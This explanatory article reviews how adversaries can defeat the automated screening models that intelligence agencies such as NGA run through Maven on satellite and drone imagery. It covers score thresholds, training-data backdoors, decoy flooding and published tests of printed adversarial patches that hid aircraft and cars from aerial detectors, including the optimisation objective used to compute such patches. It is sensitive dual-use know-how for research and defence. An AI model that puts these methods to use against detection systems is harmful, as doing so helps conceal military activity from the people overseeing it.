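# Adversarial manipulation of automated screening in intelligence imagery analysis

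## How imagery is screened automatically and how screening can be made to fail

Intelligence agencies photograph the ground from satellites, aircraft and drones, and imagery analysts examine the pictures for signs of military activity, such as vehicles, missile sites and new construction. For most of the field's history, analysts did all the searching by eye. Agencies now give part of the search to a screening model, software that searches imagery for objects or changes and marks what analysts should look at. An adversary can therefore try to hide activity not only by using camouflage to deceive analysts, but also by manipulating the screening model so that analysts may never look at the picture.

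How much this matters depends on how far agencies rely on the software, and their reliance is still mixed. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes in *Sensing the Threat* that American analysts still do much of their scanning by hand, despite Maven, the Pentagon's screening programme begun in 2017. She wants software to make the first pass everywhere, with manual scanning reserved for cases that someone can justify. Analysts would then have far fewer chances to spot an object that the software missed.

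### From the satellite to the analyst's screen

Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* that the objects his agency looks for take up two hundred-thousandths of a percent of the field of view, and added that he had obscured the exact figure. In an image of 900 million pixels, that share is 180 pixels, a square about 13 pixels on a side.

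Software first cuts such an image into tiles, because shrinking it to a size that a model can process would erase the object. *You Only Look Twice* (2018), an early detector for satellite imagery, used hundreds or thousands of tiles per image and overlapped neighbouring tiles by 15 percent so that no ground went unexamined. Tile size is a compromise, because small tiles keep small objects legible but cut large ones in two. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for drones that change altitude in flight.

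The model then processes each tile and returns detections, each with a location, an object label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Whitworth said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that people label objects in existing images, the labels are used to make a model, and the model processes new images to produce detections that people can use. Because tiles overlap, one truck may produce several detections, which the software merges. The software also discards every detection with a score below a set threshold.

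People choose the minimum score for a detection using ordinary images. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) describes a system that counts buildings and normally keeps detections scoring at least 0.5. For densely built scenes, it runs the model again on enlarged tiles and accepts scores down to 0.3 on those tiles. The researchers picked these values because they reduced counting errors on a set of images reserved for tuning. A threshold tuned this way on ordinary buildings has no deliberate margin for objects altered to score low.

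The last step in automated screening is ranking the detections for human review. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) reports an earlier experiment over about 90,000 square kilometres of the Chinese coast, in which software cut the area that people had to search to about 135 square kilometres. Reviewers checked some 2,100 candidate locations in 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than a search by eye. The software grouped neighbouring detections and put the strongest groups first. This step lost a real missile site. Although the model had scored the site at 99.999 percent, the grouping software discarded it as a stray because it had no neighbouring detections, so none of the six reviewers saw it.

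### A score below the threshold

Suppose software cuts an image into 1,000 tiles, ten of which contain one military truck each, and the threshold is 0.5. The model scores eight of the trucks above 0.5 and two below. It also scores twelve sheds and farm vehicles above 0.5. An analyst receives 20 tiles instead of 1,000. The twelve sheds and farm vehicles are false alarms, detections where nothing of interest is present, and the two low-scoring trucks are missed detections. Recall, the share of real objects that the model flags, is 8 out of 10:

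recall = flagged real objects ÷ (flagged real objects + missed detections) = 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80 percent

One of the eight trucks drops from a score of 0.62 to 0.44 on the next pass after its crew changes how it looks from above. Nothing else in that tile reaches 0.5, so the software sends the analyst nothing from it, and recall falls to 70 percent. The truck may still be plain to anyone who opens the tile, since the crew only had to lower its score by more than 0.12, not make it invisible or bring the score near zero.

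A lower threshold would bring the truck back, but it would also let in more false detections. *Oriented Feature Alignment for Fine-grained Object Recognition in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2021) notes that higher thresholds give more credible detections, while lower ones give higher recall. *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images* (2018) reports that an older detection method, when pushed to high recall, produced at least one detection in almost every one of 1,536 tiles, which would have left human reviewers with nearly the whole set to check. The paper's newer neural network produced detections in far fewer tiles. A better model therefore eases the trade-off, but an agency that fears manipulation still cannot simply lower the threshold to zero.

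### Objects and changes, light and radar

Finding the trucks above is a case of object detection, in which a model compares each tile with what it has learned from labelled examples of a class. Change detection compares a new image with earlier images of the same place and flags differences. US intelligence uses the two for different purposes, according to an interview in The Cipher Brief: warning of trouble depends on noticing anomalies, while targeting depends on telling one thing from another, such as a combatant from a non-combatant. Change detection may still flag a repainted launcher that an object detector no longer recognises if the launcher arrived since the last pass, but not if it was already there in the earlier images.

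The way to manipulate screening also depends on the kind of image. Optical sensors record light, so they need daylight and a clear sky, and their pictures look like photographs. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from reflected radio waves, by day or night and through cloud. Its pictures are usually grey, with bright spots where surfaces reflect strongly. The flat faces and right angles of man-made objects tend to produce these spots. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues remark that a SAR analyst can tell apart military vehicles that a layperson probably could not, and that this need for specialists makes SAR analysis attractive to automate. An adversary can manipulate optical images with paint and printed patterns, but manipulating a SAR image requires reflectors or transmitters that change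 the radio energy reaching the receiver.

### Four routes of manipulation

An adversary can interfere at four points, and the access it needs differs a good deal between them.

Changing the scene means altering the object or its surroundings before the sensor passes over. The adversary needs access only to its own equipment and ground. Methods include nets, paint and the adversarial patch, a pattern that covers a small part of the image and is computed to make a model fail. Several teams have tried to hide vehicles from aerial detectors with printed patches. Zhang and colleagues treat changing the scene as the realistic route for a military opponent. The main drawback is that the adversary does not control the angle, distance or light in which the sensor will record the scene.

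An adversary who can change the image file controls every pixel and can make alterations too slight for a person to see. To do this, the adversary must break into a computer network somewhere between the sensor and the model. Zhang and colleagues exclude this route from their scenario, partly because an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. That is a fair point about priorities, but an intruder might well prefer to keep the system running and trusted by its users than to visibly break it. The number of networks between the sensor and the model may also be growing. Pierson urges agencies to use commercial imagery and analysis as their first layer, and each company in that chain has its own network.

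An adversary can plant data in training, before the model is in use, if they control some of the training images, their labels, the training code or a model that a supplier delivers. Such an attack can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the image. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) identifies backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model later processes. The adversary must plant the behaviour during training and later get the trigger into view. Screening models need regular retraining to keep up with new equipment, and each round takes in new data, so adversaries have repeated opportunities to plant a backdoor.

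An adversary can also flood the system with decoys, which are objects or markings made to be mistaken for real targets, to cause as many false alarms as possible. This requires materials and somewhere to put them, but no access to any computer. In the scenario of Zhang and colleagues, false alarms tie up the people who review detections until the agency has to ignore the software. In the missile-site experiment, 2,100 candidates were reviewed in 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each, so at that rate another 2,100 would take a reviewer less than an hour. But people can reject a candidate that quickly only if it looks wrong at a glance. A convincing decoy takes longer and may require a second image from another sensor. If the agency raises its detection threshold to shorten the queue, it also discards low-scoring real objects, so the decoys help to hide them.

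### Why a person and a model fail on different images

An analyst who sees a shape under a tarpaulin can infer what it is from the tracks leading up to it, its shadow and the fuel truck parked alongside. A screening model relies on visual features, which are patterns in the pixels that separated labelled trucks from everything else during training. These features usually match what people would call truck-like, but training does not guarantee that they will.

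Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how far the two can come apart. They took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported that, for every network and image tested, a change that a person could hardly see made the network misclassify the image. In one test, a model that had recognised pictures of cars no longer did so after they were altered. The paper called the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers had fooled spam filters in a similar way in 2004, and NIST credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with independently finding much the same method in 2013.

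In the paper's most telling comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to some handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the model still got 51 percent right. They gave other digits a computed change roughly one-sixteenth as strong, which left them legible, and the model got none right. The model could therefore handle random noise, arguably better than a person would, but failed when a change targeted the particular features on which its answer depended. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even very accurate classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. The problem has persisted through a decade of proposed defences, and theorists were still working on its causes in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

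An attacker who can only alter the scene has little use for a method that changes every pixel. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see and computed a pattern that would work against many backgrounds, positions and sizes. They printed it as a sticker. A model labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When the sticker was placed beside the banana, the model labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. They argued that a classifier has to give one label to the whole picture, so it learns to respond to the most salient item, and that the patch was more salient to the model than any real object.

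That explanation also limits what the result means for screening. A detector labels each object separately, and Brown and colleagues expected one to report their patch as an additional toaster without affecting the rest of the picture. Hiding an object from a detector is harder, because the pattern has to suppress many overlapping candidate boxes at different scales. A patch is also visible to people, though Brown and colleagues thought that those who noticed one might take it for art. An analyst who found a bright, meaningless pattern on the roof of a vehicle would more likely investigate, so the patch protects the vehicle only as long as nobody looks at that image tile.

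Models also fail without a computed attack when an image is unlike anything in their training data. When Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone, one of their three models often labelled it a building, even with no adversarial pattern in view. None of the three had a class for Jeeps, and two had not been built for desert scenes. An adversary can easily create unfamiliar images on purpose. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the software had marked as uncertain and found 100 made to evade it. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred their images without using optimisation. Military equipment can also become unfamiliar to a model as it changes. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their vehicles and practise deception.

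### What the adversary has to know

Computed patterns require knowledge of the target model, and researchers classify attacks by how much the adversary has. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model completely, including its structure and internal values. In a black-box attack, the adversary has no access to the internals but may be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. NIST calls the range between them grey-box; an adversary might, for instance, know the model's design but not its training data. A foreign military is unlikely to get many chances to submit images to a classified screening model, so it would probably have to build a substitute, compute an attack against that, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

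Szegedy and colleagues had already found that their adversarial examples transferred very unevenly between models. Among six small models for reading digits, examples computed against one caused errors in another at rates from 2 to 87 percent. Zhang and colleagues at RAND later measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker knows less about the model. Their target model classified everyday photographs with 73 percent accuracy. A white-box attack cut that to 8 percent, and a black-box attack, in which the attacker assembled its own training data and guessed the model's design wrongly, cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy about the model therefore preserved ten percentage points of accuracy. The test used a simple model and altered the image files directly, and the RAND team cautioned that results would vary from case to case.

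Attacks must also transfer from digital to physical form, and they lose more of their effectiveness in this step. Brown and colleagues tested a printed patch on a phone application it was not designed for, and the patch fooled the application only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) still lists the gap between digital design and physical use among the field's persistent problems. Screening models are detectors, their owners keep them secret, and the adversary usually has to act by changing the scene. Researchers have tested this combination least. *ColorFD* (2026) reports that black-box attacks on object detectors have received significantly less attention than other kinds, and proposes one for overhead imagery.

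## Maven, a screening system in service

Maven, the American screening programme, is probably the system that foreign militaries would most like to defeat, and officials have described it in enough detail to show where a manipulated image would do damage. The name covers both NGA Maven, a set of screening models that NGA runs on imagery, and the Maven Smart System, a digital map and planning tool from the software company Palantir. Military commands see the models' detections on this map beside other intelligence. An adversary who hides a vehicle from NGA's models also keeps it off the map, unless another source reveals it.

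### From drone video to a programme of record

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming more than analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Katrina Manson's book on the programme, describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. The first model went to the Middle East in December 2017 to find objects in video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. After a week it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

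Marine colonel Drew Cukor, the project's chief, wanted more than labelled video. In Manson's account, he imagined a map with white dots that a user could click to get coordinates for a strike. Google, an early contractor, did not renew its contract, so Cukor took the idea to Palantir, where it became the Maven Smart System.

NGA took control of the imagery side of Maven in December 2022, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took the rest, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). NGA's website dates the handover to January 2023. In November 2023, Maven became a programme of record, which gave it a regular place in the defence budget.

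A second handover began on 9 March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Smart System become a separate programme of record by the end of September, and that its administration pass from NGA to the CDAO. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes the memo. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Manson said that in theory nothing would change for NGA's own Maven, though she meant to check. The Pentagon has since renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America noted in November. Under this arrangement, one office runs the map and a different agency runs the imagery models, so the people who first suffer from a missed detection may have little insight into why it happened.

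The Smart System has grown well beyond imagery. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). He also said it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

### From the image to the commander's map

Maven takes in still images and video from satellites, surveillance aircraft and other sensors. NGA divides the work into full-motion video and broad-area search of overhead images, and by 2024 the satellite work used both optical and SAR images from government and commercial satellites. How specific the models' labels must be depends on their use. Pierson notes that an analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting may require knowing whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90. More specific labels need more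 training images of each variant, which are hard to get.

NGA's analysts then use the detections to decide which imagery to examine first, as the agency's director told Congress in April 2026 (Bredenkamp, 2026, in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). The detections also feed "multiple other platforms", according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk (2025) reported that by May 2025 people were using Maven through more than 35 software tools.

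The most important of these is the Smart System, which every US combatant command uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It combines detections with signals intelligence and other data from 179 feeds, the latest public count that Manson knew of. Stanley demonstrated it in March 2026. A user can turn something on the map into an item in a workflow with three mouse clicks. The software then proposes courses of action and helps staff choose which aircraft or other asset should deal with the target.

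Public accounts do not make clear whether an NGA analyst checks a detection before a command sees it. Analysts probably do not check every one, because there are too many. Whitworth, who led NGA until November 2025, spoke in May 2025 of millions of detections a day. Two million a day would be about 138 for each of NGA's roughly 14,500 employees and contractors, many of whom do other work, so software or users in the commands must do some of the sorting. Whitworth also said in September 2025 that Maven would begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, which would mean that analysts had no part in producing some reports.

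Whitworth has stressed that people want corroboration before they act. In Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, he said that telling an enemy from a non-enemy takes several layers of evidence. Corroboration protects well against decoys and false alarms, because someone who doubts a detection can look for a second source. It protects less against missed detections, because nobody seeks corroboration for an object that never appeared on the map, so another sensor would have to find the object independently.

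### Volume, speed and computing power

Most of the performance figures NGA has made public measure how much imagery Maven handles and how fast. Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in an undated Defense Daily article, *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, that analysts went through 40 percent more sensor imagery in a year with Maven's help. In May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024.

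Latency, the time between an object showing up and a model detecting it, fell by 80 percent in the year to spring 2025. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best way to measure a year's progress is how quickly NGA runs images through its models. But latency is measured only for objects that the models detect, so the figure would not worsen if they missed a manipulated truck.

Faster screening also speeds up the work of the people who depend on it. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a targeting cell in one exercise cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Split among 20 people, that would leave each person 72 seconds per decision, which is enough to examine what the software presents but leaves little time to consider what it left out.

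Computing power could become a limit. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA had bought enough to meet demand, but warned that this might be temporary. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) listed money for AI computing among the agency's priorities. Emelia Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop in 2026 that there had been a "compute gap" around the Smart System, which she attributed to the system not yet being a programme of record. NGA's request for fiscal 2027 again includes money for storage and computing, and Bredenkamp expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal 2032. If computing power falls short, somebody has to choose which images the models process first, and the rest produce no detections, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

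### How accurate it is without an adversary

The most widely quoted comparison of Maven with people dates from 2024 and is now out of date. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, though Maven's figure fell to 30 percent in snow. The numbers come from Bloomberg, as reported by the news site Nordot, which gives no figure for soldiers in snow. They resemble recall, but are hard to interpret without the detection threshold and the number of false alarms.

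Snow was a problem partly because the training images came mostly from deserts. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Manson says, the models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or even to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pressed their contractors for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks that was trying to reach Kyiv. The models then started to find things. A weakness of this kind can therefore be temporary, but the column, parked on open roads, provided unusually many training examples, and an army that hides its vehicles well would provide far fewer.

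Moving a model from one setting to another was still difficult in 2026. GZERO Media (2026) lists this among the technology's limits in its introduction to an interview with Manson. Manson also recounts an attempt to adapt Maven's models from satellite images to drone cameras, using a large collection of data on Chinese ships. The adapted models recognised a Chinese destroyer some of the time.

Human screeners also miss things, and in Afghanistan the models began to pick out people in video whom the screeners had not seen. Tiredness is one reason. According to Stanley, the original case for Maven was that people who stare at a screen for 16 hours get distracted. NGA now says Maven has improved its models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no figures. Given the pace of progress in computer vision since 2024, this is quite believable for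 ordinary images. However, a model could have higher recall than analysts across a year's imagery and still do much worse than they would on the few vehicles that an adversary has altered.

There is little independent evidence. The inspectors general of NGA and the Pentagon jointly evaluated how well NGA had integrated Maven, but the final report is classified, according to the public entry for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*. The unclassified summary credits NGA with "significant progress" but also reports that the agency had no formal process for setting priorities among Maven's capabilities. It recommends a documented way for users to submit needs and have them addressed. This bears on manipulation because a unit that notices its models missing freshly repainted vehicles needs a reliable way to get the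 models retrained.

Maven also needs a way to distinguish an attack from ordinary error. If a model misses four tanks in ten under normal conditions, one more missed tank is unlikely to arouse suspicion. Snow may also reduce detection enough that an adversary can wait for it instead of altering anything.

### How much the software decides

The more often people look only at what the software flags, the more all of this matters. Pierson thinks this is still the exception. In her paper, published in August 2026 with information current to early January, she argues that American agencies mostly confine computer vision to pilots, demonstrations and narrow missions, and work manually everywhere else.

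She blames institutions more than technology. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures prevent changes to a model after it passes. In her account, the deeper obstacle is that analysts are personally accountable for judgements that may lead to military action and build their reputations on finding things, so they treat a model's output as advice and check the images themselves. She compares them to radiologists, whose hospitals get the most from AI when software checks a scan first and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis.

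NGA's public statements give a different impression, with millions of detections a day, tens of thousands of users and, according to its Office of Inspector General, operational use across the analytic workforce. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The detection count doesn't measure how many images people skipped because the models detected nothing. Many of the users work in military commands, where Maven mainly serves targeting, while Pierson is writing about imagery analysis as a whole. NGA was still expanding its own analysts' access to the Smart System in May 2025, when it awarded Palantir $28 million for that purpose. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, has also called full-scale adoption a work in progress.

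Nobody has published the share of imagery on which software alone decides what people see. A simple calculation shows why it would be worth knowing. Let N be the number of objects that an adversary has altered, s the share of them in images that people open only after a detection, r the model's ordinary recall and r′ its recall on the altered objects. If people recognise every object in the images they do open, then

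extra objects missed through manipulation = N × s × (r − r′)

Suppose an adversary alters 100 launchers, and the alteration cuts recall from 60 to 10 percent. If software alone decides for a tenth of the images, the alteration causes it to miss 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 more launchers. If software decides for nine-tenths, the same attack on the same model causes it to miss 45 more. Manual scanning, which Pierson regards as a bottleneck, also currently limits the damage.

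A strong argument for automated screening is that analysts can scan by hand only the images they have time to open. If no analyst would have looked at an area anyway, a manipulated model leaves the agency no worse informed, except that the agency may now believe the area is empty. An agency that refused to rely on software would leave more ground unexamined every year as the data grew. If the number of analysts and their pace stayed the same while the volume of imagery tripled, the share they could scan by hand would fall to a third of today's.

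So s is likely to rise whether or not agencies follow her advice. Pierson complains that they expect AI systems to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once, a higher standard than they set for people. That standard seems sensible for a model that will screen images no person opens, though it may be unfair for ordinary images. One successful method of hiding could work everywhere the model runs, whereas different analysts will not all make the same mistake.

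### From known objects to anomalies

Maven has mainly looked for things people specified in advance. Whitworth told Defense One in spring 2025 that the next stage would flag anomalies, such as an enemy truck where none was expected or a weapons facility that is suddenly very busy or idle. NGA would need models that reason about detections rather than just produce them, including models of "behaviors that we want to prioritize".

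Another NGA programme, the Analytic Services Production Environment (ASPEN), has a similar aim. It began in May 2023 as a five-year effort to modernise how analysts work with imagery, and Whitworth described it as only partly based on AI. NGA wants it to establish the normal pattern of activity at known places and to search for unknown behaviour at unknown ones. In July 2026 the agency asked companies for AI that detects changes worldwide, though for its basic mapping data rather than for military warning (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*).

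This shift would make some kinds of hiding harder. A repainted launcher still needs fuel, guards and a road, and a model trained on the usual traffic at a site could flag those, so the adversary would have to disguise the whole routine as well as the launcher.

Other kinds of manipulation might become easier. If the anomaly model works from counts of detected vehicles, hiding vehicles from the object detector also lowers the count, so a base that is filling up can look normal. An adversary could also increase activity slowly, so that the model comes to treat the higher level as normal. Armies have long used repeated exercises to dull an opponent's attention in a similar way. The new models' recall will also be harder to measure, because it isn't clear what counts as an anomaly and analysts have far fewer examples of anomalies than labelled pictures of tanks.

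The number of models and of people building them is also growing. In 2025 NGA was testing GAMBLER, a system that would let troops in the field build their own models from drone and hand-held sensor data. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that Markham said in 2026 that NGA has neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch and wants industry to supply them. It also reports that the agency was running a campaign to accredit computer vision models. Using a mixture of models helps the defender because an alteration that fools one may not fool another, but it also means that more organisations handle the training data.

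### Chinese screening of American forces

American forces are also subject to such screening. The best-known public example is MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, which uses AI to filter Chinese and Western satellite images, some of them commercially available. Before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, it published pictures of aircraft, including American F-22 fighters, gathering at Israel's Ovda airbase. It later released images of aerial tankers, two aircraft carriers on the move, and aircraft at bases in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Chinese government owns 5.5 percent of the company, which holds a military standards certificate but is not part of the armed forces. In May 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on it for assisting Iran.

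MizarVision's pictures show that a private firm can find and label large aircraft at known airbases, which is much easier than finding a camouflaged launcher in a forest. Outsiders can't measure the firm's recall from these pictures, because it publishes what it found and has no reason to advertise what it missed. Nor can they tell how much of the searching its software did and how much its staff did. Even less is visible about what the Chinese military itself uses. Pierson warns that Chinese forces could detect movements and construction across a whole theatre in near-real time while American commanders wait for human review, but she presents this as a consequence to prepare for and gives no performance figures for any Chinese system.

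## Printed patterns that hide vehicles from aerial detectors

Large aircraft at a known airbase are easy for software to find and difficult to cover with a net. In 2020 a Dutch team asked whether a patterned sheet over a small part of an aircraft could hide it from a detector. Other researchers have since printed such patterns, put them on cars and photographed them from above. To copy these experiments, an adversary would need a printer, its own vehicles and, in most cases, complete knowledge of the detector.

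### Aircraft in digital images

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tested camouflage patterns only digitally. Most of the team came from the Dutch research organisation TNO, and two came from the defence ministry. They pasted the patterns onto aircraft in a public collection of about 2,800 satellite and Google Earth images, then ran YOLOv2 on the altered images. YOLO is a family of fast detectors that process an image in one pass, and version 2 is now many generations old.

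Any sheet hides the part of the aircraft under it, so the team compared each computed pattern with random noise of the same size. They measured the damage in average precision, which combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real, across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. A computed pattern covering 4 percent of the box around each aircraft cut average precision to 5.6 percent, while noise of the same size cut it to 52.3 percent. A computed pattern covering 1 percent of the box cut it to 37.8 percent, while noise left it at 94.0 percent. The smaller pattern did less damage overall, but nearly all of that damage came from the computed design.

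In one image of jet fighters, the detector missed one of the aircraft overlaid with noise and gave the rest scores of 0.45 to 0.78. It gave the aircraft overlaid with a computed pattern scores of 0.01 to 0.04, except for one at 0.14. No agency could lower its threshold far enough to detect those aircraft without getting an unmanageable number of false alarms.

A pattern beside the aircraft cut average precision only to 83.3 percent. Muting the colours would make a pattern harder for an analyst to notice, but it also removed much of the effect. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the larger pattern to the smaller one's size, it beat noise by 23.6 percentage points, whereas the pattern computed for that size beat noise by 56. They never printed a pattern, though they thought a printed one would probably work about as well.

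### How the search for a pattern works

Most of these studies use much the same method. A program starts with a random pattern, pastes it onto vehicles in a set of training images and runs the detector. It then alters the pattern slightly to lower the detector's score, and repeats this thousands of times without changing the detector. In a white-box attack, the program can use the detector's internal values to calculate which alterations will lower the score.

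A pattern that works in only one picture is of little use on a real vehicle, so the program varies the size, angle, brightness and contrast each time it pastes the pattern. It also penalises patterns that a printer or camera would spoil. In general form, the search looks for the pattern P that will

minimise: average over simulated views of (the detector's highest score) + a × U(P) + b × R(P)

where U(P) measures how far the colours lie from those a printer can reproduce, R(P) measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, and a and b set how much each penalty counts. In YOLO detectors of this period, the score in question is the objectness score, the model's confidence that a box contains any object at all. If it falls low enough, the software discards the box whatever label it would have given the object.

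### Cars photographed from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested printed patterns on and around real cars, which the Dutch team had not done. Working in Adelaide, they computed the patterns against a YOLOv3 car detector that they had trained themselves, so they had full knowledge of it. They printed one design for car roofs and another to lie on the ground around a car, so that a driver could park inside it. They filmed a side street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

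Two pictures taken outdoors at different moments never match exactly. Du and colleagues therefore averaged the car's objectness score over all the frames with a pattern and over all those without:

score ratio = average score with the pattern ÷ average score without it

A ratio of 1 means the pattern had no effect, and a lower ratio is better for the attacker. In the side street, roof patterns on a grey car and a white car gave ratios from 0.197 to 0.343, in sun and shade, parked and moving. Results in the car park were less consistent. A blue car in shade had a ratio of 0.208, a grey car in sun 0.509 and a white car in sun 0.746, so the white car kept about three-quarters of its score.

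The team could not run every combination, partly because drone flights needed approval from the aviation authorities. The car park trials used a different car, different lighting and a higher camera than the street trials, so it is unclear which of these differences weakened the pattern. In digital tests on the same car park, the roof pattern had cut scores by 88 percent on average, so the simulation did not predict how poorly it might work outdoors.

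This was one of the first real tests of such patterns from the air. It provides little evidence about systems now in service because it used YOLOv3, a detector from 2018.

### Roof patterns and patterns around the car

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared the same two designs. They computed new patterns and ran new digital tests, again against YOLOv3 and with full knowledge of the model. They credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and every score ratio and frame total in it matches the earlier paper, so the two papers provide only one set of physical results.

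For the digital tests, Woo and Lee could compare the same image before and after adding a pattern. They used a measure that Du and colleagues had also introduced:

average reduction = average over all cars of (score before − score after) ÷ score before

Patterns around the car did best on this measure, with an average reduction of 85.51 percent, but the roof patterns did better outdoors. Only two pairs of physical trials compare the designs on the same car under the same conditions, and in both pairs the car was parked in the sun in the side street.

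| Test | Roof pattern | Pattern around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital: average reduction in score (higher favours the attacker) | 72.59% | 85.51% |
| Digital: average precision, 56.22% without a pattern (lower favours the attacker) | 5.98% | 7.46% |
| Physical: score ratio, grey car (lower favours the attacker) | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Physical: score ratio, white car (lower favours the attacker) | 0.285 | 0.748 |

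In digital tests, the ground patterns reduced the score by an average of 85.51 percent, leaving about 0.14 of the original. Outdoors, cars inside these patterns kept 0.43 and 0.75 of their original scores, so the design lost much of its effect. The roof pattern left about 0.27 of the score digitally and 0.20 to 0.34 in the street trials, so it worked nearly as well outdoors. This comparison is approximate because the two measures use different averages.

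Woo and Lee suggest that the designs affect different cues. A pattern on the ground changes the context that the detector associates with a car, such as road texture, shadow and the contrast at the car's edges. A computer can position the pattern exactly every time, but on a real street a slightly misplaced strip, an oblique view or a partly hidden edge changes how it lines up with the car. A roof pattern moves with the car and stays in view. This explanation is sensible, but nobody has tested it directly. Another possibility is that the camera recorded less detail from the ground strips because they were much narrower than the roof panel.

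The reversal is uncertain. It rests on two cars in one street, and Du and colleagues never tried the ground design in the car park because the cars stood too close together. The roof pattern was also already slightly ahead in the digital tests when measured by average precision.

Woo and Lee also tested the ground pattern with different penalties on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With no penalty, the average reduction was only 33 percent. A moderate penalty raised it to about 80 percent, but a very heavy one lowered it to 47 percent because the pattern had faded towards a single colour. Some smoothness evidently helps even before printing.

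### When a lower score becomes a missed detection

Most of these figures describe scores, but an agency misses a vehicle only when its score falls below the threshold. Suppose a detector gives a car a score of 0.90 and the threshold is 0.5. At a score ratio of 0.25, the car averages about 0.23, so the software would normally discard it. At a ratio of 0.746, it averages about 0.67 and still reaches the analyst.

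A detector can still find a car in many frames even if the car's average score is below the threshold. A car that scores 0.9 in half the frames and nearly zero in the rest averages about 0.45, but the detector finds it half the time. Du and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, the share of frames in which the detector finds the car with the pattern, divided by the share in which it finds the car without the pattern. They plotted this ratio for the roof patterns at every threshold, and it differed a good deal between the three cars.

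The difference is greatest in video. The footage ran at 25 frames a second, so a car detected in only one frame in ten would still produce two or three detections every second. A satellite may take only one picture on each pass, in which case a single low score is enough to hide the car. The same pattern could therefore be useless against a circling drone but quite effective against a satellite, if it still worked at the coarser resolution.

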